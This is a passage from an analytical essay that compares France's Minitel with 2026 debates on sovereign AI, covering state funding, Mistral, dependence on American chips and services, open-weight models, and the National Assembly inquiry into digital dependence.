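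Any delay was temporary. In a report to the government after Hourtin, the politician Patrick Bloche wrote that France was catching up quickly in some areas and too slowly in others. Krim counts the later spread of broadband over telephone lines as one of the country's successes. By 2018, French households were about as likely to have high-speed internet as those in other Western countries.

### What carried over

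Minitel may also have helped the internet's adoption in France by getting people used to doing business online. *French Minitel, Internet and the Superhighway* (Dauncey, 1997) argues that Minitel made French society aware of new information technology. In 1994, 1.2 million French households bought something through Minitel, while 800,000 American households bought something on the internet. In 1995, the French used Minitel for about 35% of bank account checks.

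The French were shopping by Minitel in 1992, but still on a small scale. By Théry's figures, Minitel accounted for 11.2 per cent of distance sales that year, and distance sales were 2.58 per cent of all retail, so about 0.3 per cent of retail spending went through Minitel.

The habit of buying on Minitel would not necessarily transfer to the Web. The OECD attributes people's willingness to do so largely to the fact that France Télécom, a company they knew, handled the payments under French law. A foreign website that required a card number offered neither assurance. When France Télécom surveyed the companies behind Minitel services in 1997, 56 per cent said that their videotex experience gave them no advantage on the internet, and 62 per cent did not expect to make money there, although three-quarters already had a website or were planning one.

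## How Minitel is cited in debates on sovereign AI, and where the comparison holds

Writers and officials who cite Minitel today are mostly arguing about dependence on American technology in general. Few apply the comparison directly to AI.

### Who cites it, and for what

Alexander Hurst made the most enthusiastic case for the comparison in his Guardian column *If France could lead the world with Minitel in the 1980s* (2026). He groups Minitel with Concorde, high-speed trains and nuclear power as technology the postwar French state built for a collective purpose, and thinks the EU now has a chance to break free of American technology entirely. Minitel is good evidence that a European state could put a new online service in millions of homes, but poor evidence that the EU could do without American technology, since most of Minitel's service providers ran American computers.

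In his 2023 essay, which mentions AI only in passing, Krim regrets the loss of the know-how behind Minitel more than the loss of the service. He describes Minitel as one of several systems that France could once design and run almost entirely with its own manufacturers. He concedes that they did this in a closed technical environment, where manufacturers, standards bodies and telephone operators fixed the pace of innovation in advance. But he criticizes part of the French business elite for attacking Minitel in the 1990s and demanding immediate entry into the global network without checking whether French telecoms firms could prosper there.

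An undated article on UnHerd uses Minitel as a warning. It discusses the economist Mariana Mazzucato's argument that states should be more entrepreneurial, for which she cites ARPANET, the American military research network that grew into the internet, as proof. The writer agrees with much of this but calls Minitel "the great counter-example", and thinks states make bigger mistakes than private firms and cling to them longer. According to IEEE Spectrum, people in Silicon Valley who remember Minitel also tend to see it as an example of how not to build an online system.

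In 2026 the French National Assembly held an inquiry into the country's digital dependence. It heard 112 people in 45 hearings, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, and at least two of them mentioned Minitel, to make opposite points. General Dominique Luzeaux, who works on digital transformation at NATO, put it first in a list of French achievements, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 7* (2026). He found it surprising that a country with such skills relied on the servers of Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

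In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 2* (2026), Henri Verdier, a former French ambassador for digital affairs, lists France Télécom's decision to drop internet research in favour of Minitel among the strategic mistakes of French industry. This simplifies the history considerably, since the state had stopped funding Cyclades about ten years before France Télécom took that name. But the telephone administration did back the design that competed with Cyclades.

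Of these citations, only Verdier's came up in a discussion of AI, when he was answering a question about a planned AI campus, and even he did not compare Minitel with an AI programme. Anyone using Minitel as a precedent for sovereign AI therefore has to work out the comparison almost from scratch.

### What France and the EU are building

On 16 June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another 655 million euros for AI. He also promised about a million state employees a shared assistant that runs on models from Mistral, a French AI company. Estimbre (2026) reports in *655 millions d'euros pour l'IA* that 10,000 officials had tried the assistant for ten months and that it cost 700,000 euros to develop. One aim was to stop officials from secretly using American chatbots. To protect sensitive data, the government bars them from using tools such as ChatGPT (Imperatrice, 2026, *ChatGPT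 interdit aux fonctionnaires*).

The audit court put Minitel's cost up to the end of 1987 at 8.3 billion francs, or about 1.27 billion euros before adjusting for inflation. Lecornu's new funding is roughly half that. The two sums are not quite comparable, because his adds to earlier AI funding, but the French state is hardly spending on a larger scale than it did in the 1980s.

Private and foreign investment is much larger. Mistral is a partner in a data-centre campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris, along with Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train large AI models. Arnaud Saint-Martin, the member of parliament who questioned Verdier, said the main investor, Abu Dhabi's state fund MGX, was putting in 35 billion dollars. That is about fifty times what Lecornu announced. When Saint-Martin asked at a public consultation whether the project would make France more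 dependent, the organisers replied that France accepted the dependence because it had to catch up quickly. Verdier was not very worried about the buildings themselves, since nobody can quickly move a data centre abroad.

The European Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package, presented on 3 June, consists of two legislative proposals, a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for AI and digital technology in the energy sector, according to *La souveraineté numérique européenne* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Gates (2026) objects in *Europe’s Digital Sovereignty Agenda Must Include Digital Public Infrastructure* that the EU still has no coherent plan for digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments. In September two French ministers signed an agreement with industry bodies to speed up the state's use of sovereign products,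 including AI, according to numerique.gouv.fr's *Pacte Numérique et IA*.

### The American order of June 2026

A few days before Lecornu's announcement, the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its top models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Estimbre links to reports that Anthropic then switched both off worldwide and that a hundred cybersecurity experts protested.

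French officials had been warning of something like this for months. In March Verdier described how American sanctions had cut off Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, from Amazon, Uber and even some French services that relied on American payment systems. In April Bernard Benhamou, who heads a French institute for digital sovereignty, spoke of a "kill switch", as recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 19* (2026). Those sanctions had hit only a handful of individuals, while the June order applied to the citizens of every other country, including allies.

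Lecornu said that France should not depend on the goodwill of certain partners. In a speech at the VivaTech trade fair that week, President Emmanuel Macron called for support for open-source software and a preference for European technology (Lellouche, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*).

The case for sovereign AI does not depend much on how long the order lasts, because customers abroad have already lost a service this way.

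### Who controls each layer

The parts of Minitel and of an AI service do not match exactly, but they can be lined up by what they do.

| Role | Minitel in the 1980s | The French state's AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Terminals: the DGT specified them and ordered them from manufacturers in France | Chips: Nvidia designs them in the United States, and factories in Asia make most of them |
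| Shared infrastructure | Network: the state controlled Transpac and the gateways | Data centres: on French soil, with foreign investors and American chips |
| What runs the service | Hosts: private owners, mostly with American machines | Models: Mistral, a private French company with American investors |
| Services | Private providers, with the DGT's approval | Applications: the common assistant and ministries' own tools |
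| Payment | Kiosk: the operator billed users and kept about a third | Ministries pay suppliers from their budgets |

With Minitel, the state controlled the network that all traffic had to cross and left the rest of the system to others. With AI, it decides which assistant its own staff may use, and its laws apply to data centres in France, but private companies, several of them American, own what lies between. France has again given up competing in hardware, as Nora and Minc advised in 1978, but this time the state does not control the network.

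Few advocates of sovereignty in 2026 want to control every layer. Luzeaux would rather choose which dependencies to accept and make sure France can get out of them. Puel (2026), in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, looks for a middle course between total independence, which he calls an illusion, and vassalage.

The kind of dependence matters as well as the supplier's nationality. Yann Lechelle, who runs the French software company probabl.ai, points out in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2026) that buyers own a chip once they have paid for it but rent almost everything above it. If the United States stopped exports of Nvidia chips, French data centres could keep running the ones they had until they wore out or fell too far behind. The June order applied to a rented service, so users lost it at once. France's reliance on American hosts in the 1980s was milder,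 since nobody in the United States could switch off a Hewlett-Packard computer in Paris.

### The state as a customer

The DGT had a telephone monopoly, which gave it profits to spend and a bill that already reached most households. The government has no such control over AI. It can buy from Mistral and stop its own staff from using rivals' products, but households and companies choose for themselves. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who appeared at the same hearing as Lechelle, put private buyers at 80 per cent of demand.

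Government use of a service does not necessarily lead the public to adopt it. The French search engine Qwant has been the default in French government offices since January 2020, yet in 2026 it had about 1 per cent of the French market, according to figures Xinhua took from a marketing website. The DGT, by contrast, put Minitel in people's homes.

The state also has little say over what Mistral does next. Benhamou told the inquiry that American capital finances the company under a secret shareholders' agreement, and that the company might move abroad. He still wants large European technology companies, because Europe could at least restrain them without a hostile foreign government backing them. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, was not convinced, and said France had no hold over the French oil company Total while prices soared. Verdier made a similar point about data-analysis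 software, saying that changing the tyrant's nationality would not be enough.

Supporters of the French plan can reply that Minitel also depended on private companies, and that the DGT built up the market by placing orders. Lechelle says that DARPA, the American defence research agency, similarly paid the firms that became today's giants for work instead of subsidising them. Benhamou reckons that a euro of public orders is worth seven euros of subsidy to a company, though he gave no source for the figure.

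French public bodies have money they could redirect. Chatelain (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles*, estimates that they spend 1.5 billion euros a year on software from outside Europe, and that they could already replace a billion euros' worth. That is more than the whole June announcement, and it is spent every year. Developing an assistant for 700,000 euros is inexpensive for the taxpayer, but it is a very small order for an AI company, even if fees for running it are added.

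### Closed rivals and open weights

Minitel lost to an open standard, TCP/IP, which any country could adopt and no supplier could withdraw from France. The leading AI models of 2026 are closed products that American companies run on their own machines. A French service that stays separate from them is therefore not repeating Minitel's mistake of staying apart from the internet. This is the best answer supporters of sovereign AI have to anyone who cites Minitel as a warning.

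Critics can point to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Some of the strongest are Chinese. A ministry could run one on machines in France and keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing decided. It would not need the world's most capable model to draft letters and sort case files. If France only wants to keep its AI running after a foreign cut-off, it may not need to pay for a French model.

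But an open-weight model is a weaker foundation than an open standard. One company trains it and might not release the next version, and users have trouble checking what they have downloaded. Luzeaux told the inquiry that open source was both an answer and a vulnerability for AI, because a very small team of developers, in one case employees of the Russian company Yandex, can maintain code that a great many others rely on. Verdier added that a free licence does not keep a project independent, and gave the example of Mozilla, which came to depend on Google's money and developers. Europe would still need people who can train and inspect models, even if the state mostly used models trained by others. Mistral releases some of its models with open weights, so a buyer can choose a model that is both French and open-weight.

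An assistant that worked with only one company's model would most resemble Minitel, whose hosts could reach the public only through one operator's gateways. Verdier described trying to prevent something similar in 2015, when he ran the state's digital directorate. A large cloud contract was about to go out to tender, and he knew that no French company would bid. He asked for a test, before anyone signed, to show that the state could switch suppliers within fifteen days, but his colleagues in government refused. The same test on the new assistant would be a better measure of France's independence than the nationality of its model.

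### Terminals lasted years, models last months

When Minitel closed, the basic design of its terminal was about thirty years old. Companies now replace their AI models within months, which is a problem for a government that buys slowly. Verdier described officials who expect to spend two years launching a tender, three comparing the bids and five carrying out a project that then fails, and who put off starting as long as they can. He was partly mocking them, but a ministry that worked at close to that pace would receive a model several generations old.

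However, a model is far easier to replace than millions of terminals, because a ministry can change it on a server while staff keep using the same computers. The assistant therefore need not become outdated as Minitel did, provided that the contract allows the model to be changed. The cost of keeping the technology current shifts to Mistral, which has to keep training new models.

Hardware is slower to change. Lechelle thinks Europe needs ten to twenty years to catch up in making chips. The EU aims to produce a fifth of the world's advanced chips by 2030, but Xinhua reports that the EU's own auditors consider this very unlikely. Sovereign AI in France will therefore run on imported chips for the life of any current programme.

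### ARPANET and open design

UnHerd presents ARPANET as a state success and Minitel as a state failure. The American Defense Department paid for ARPANET and the French telephone administration paid for Minitel, so the contrast cannot show that governments should leave digital infrastructure to the market. France itself paid for both approaches until it dropped Cyclades, its counterpart to ARPANET.

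A critic of state projects can still object that the US government paid for research and let others build on it, while the DGT ran Minitel and came to depend on its income. This criticism is fair when a state operates the service, but it applies less when the state only buys from companies and funds them, as France does with Mistral.

If Minitel's design mattered more than who paid for it, Europe should put its money into open standards and shared software. Chatelain, in *Tout comprendre NUMERIQUE*, calls for an open, decentralised model built on digital commons. Janse van Rensburg (2026), in *Open tools are not enough*, replies that open protocols will not give Europe its own technology and that this requires a state. France's experience after Minitel gives this reply some support. France moved to an open network, and American companies soon dominated the services on it. Krim adds that technical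 control of the internet itself stayed largely American.

Verdier offered India's payment system as a way to combine the two. The Indian state requires every bank to support a free common interface, and more than six hundred private payment services compete on top of it. The system costs little because the state sets the rules for connecting and does not have to run vast data centres. Google still has most of the market, but it owns neither the data nor the infrastructure and cannot shut out competitors.
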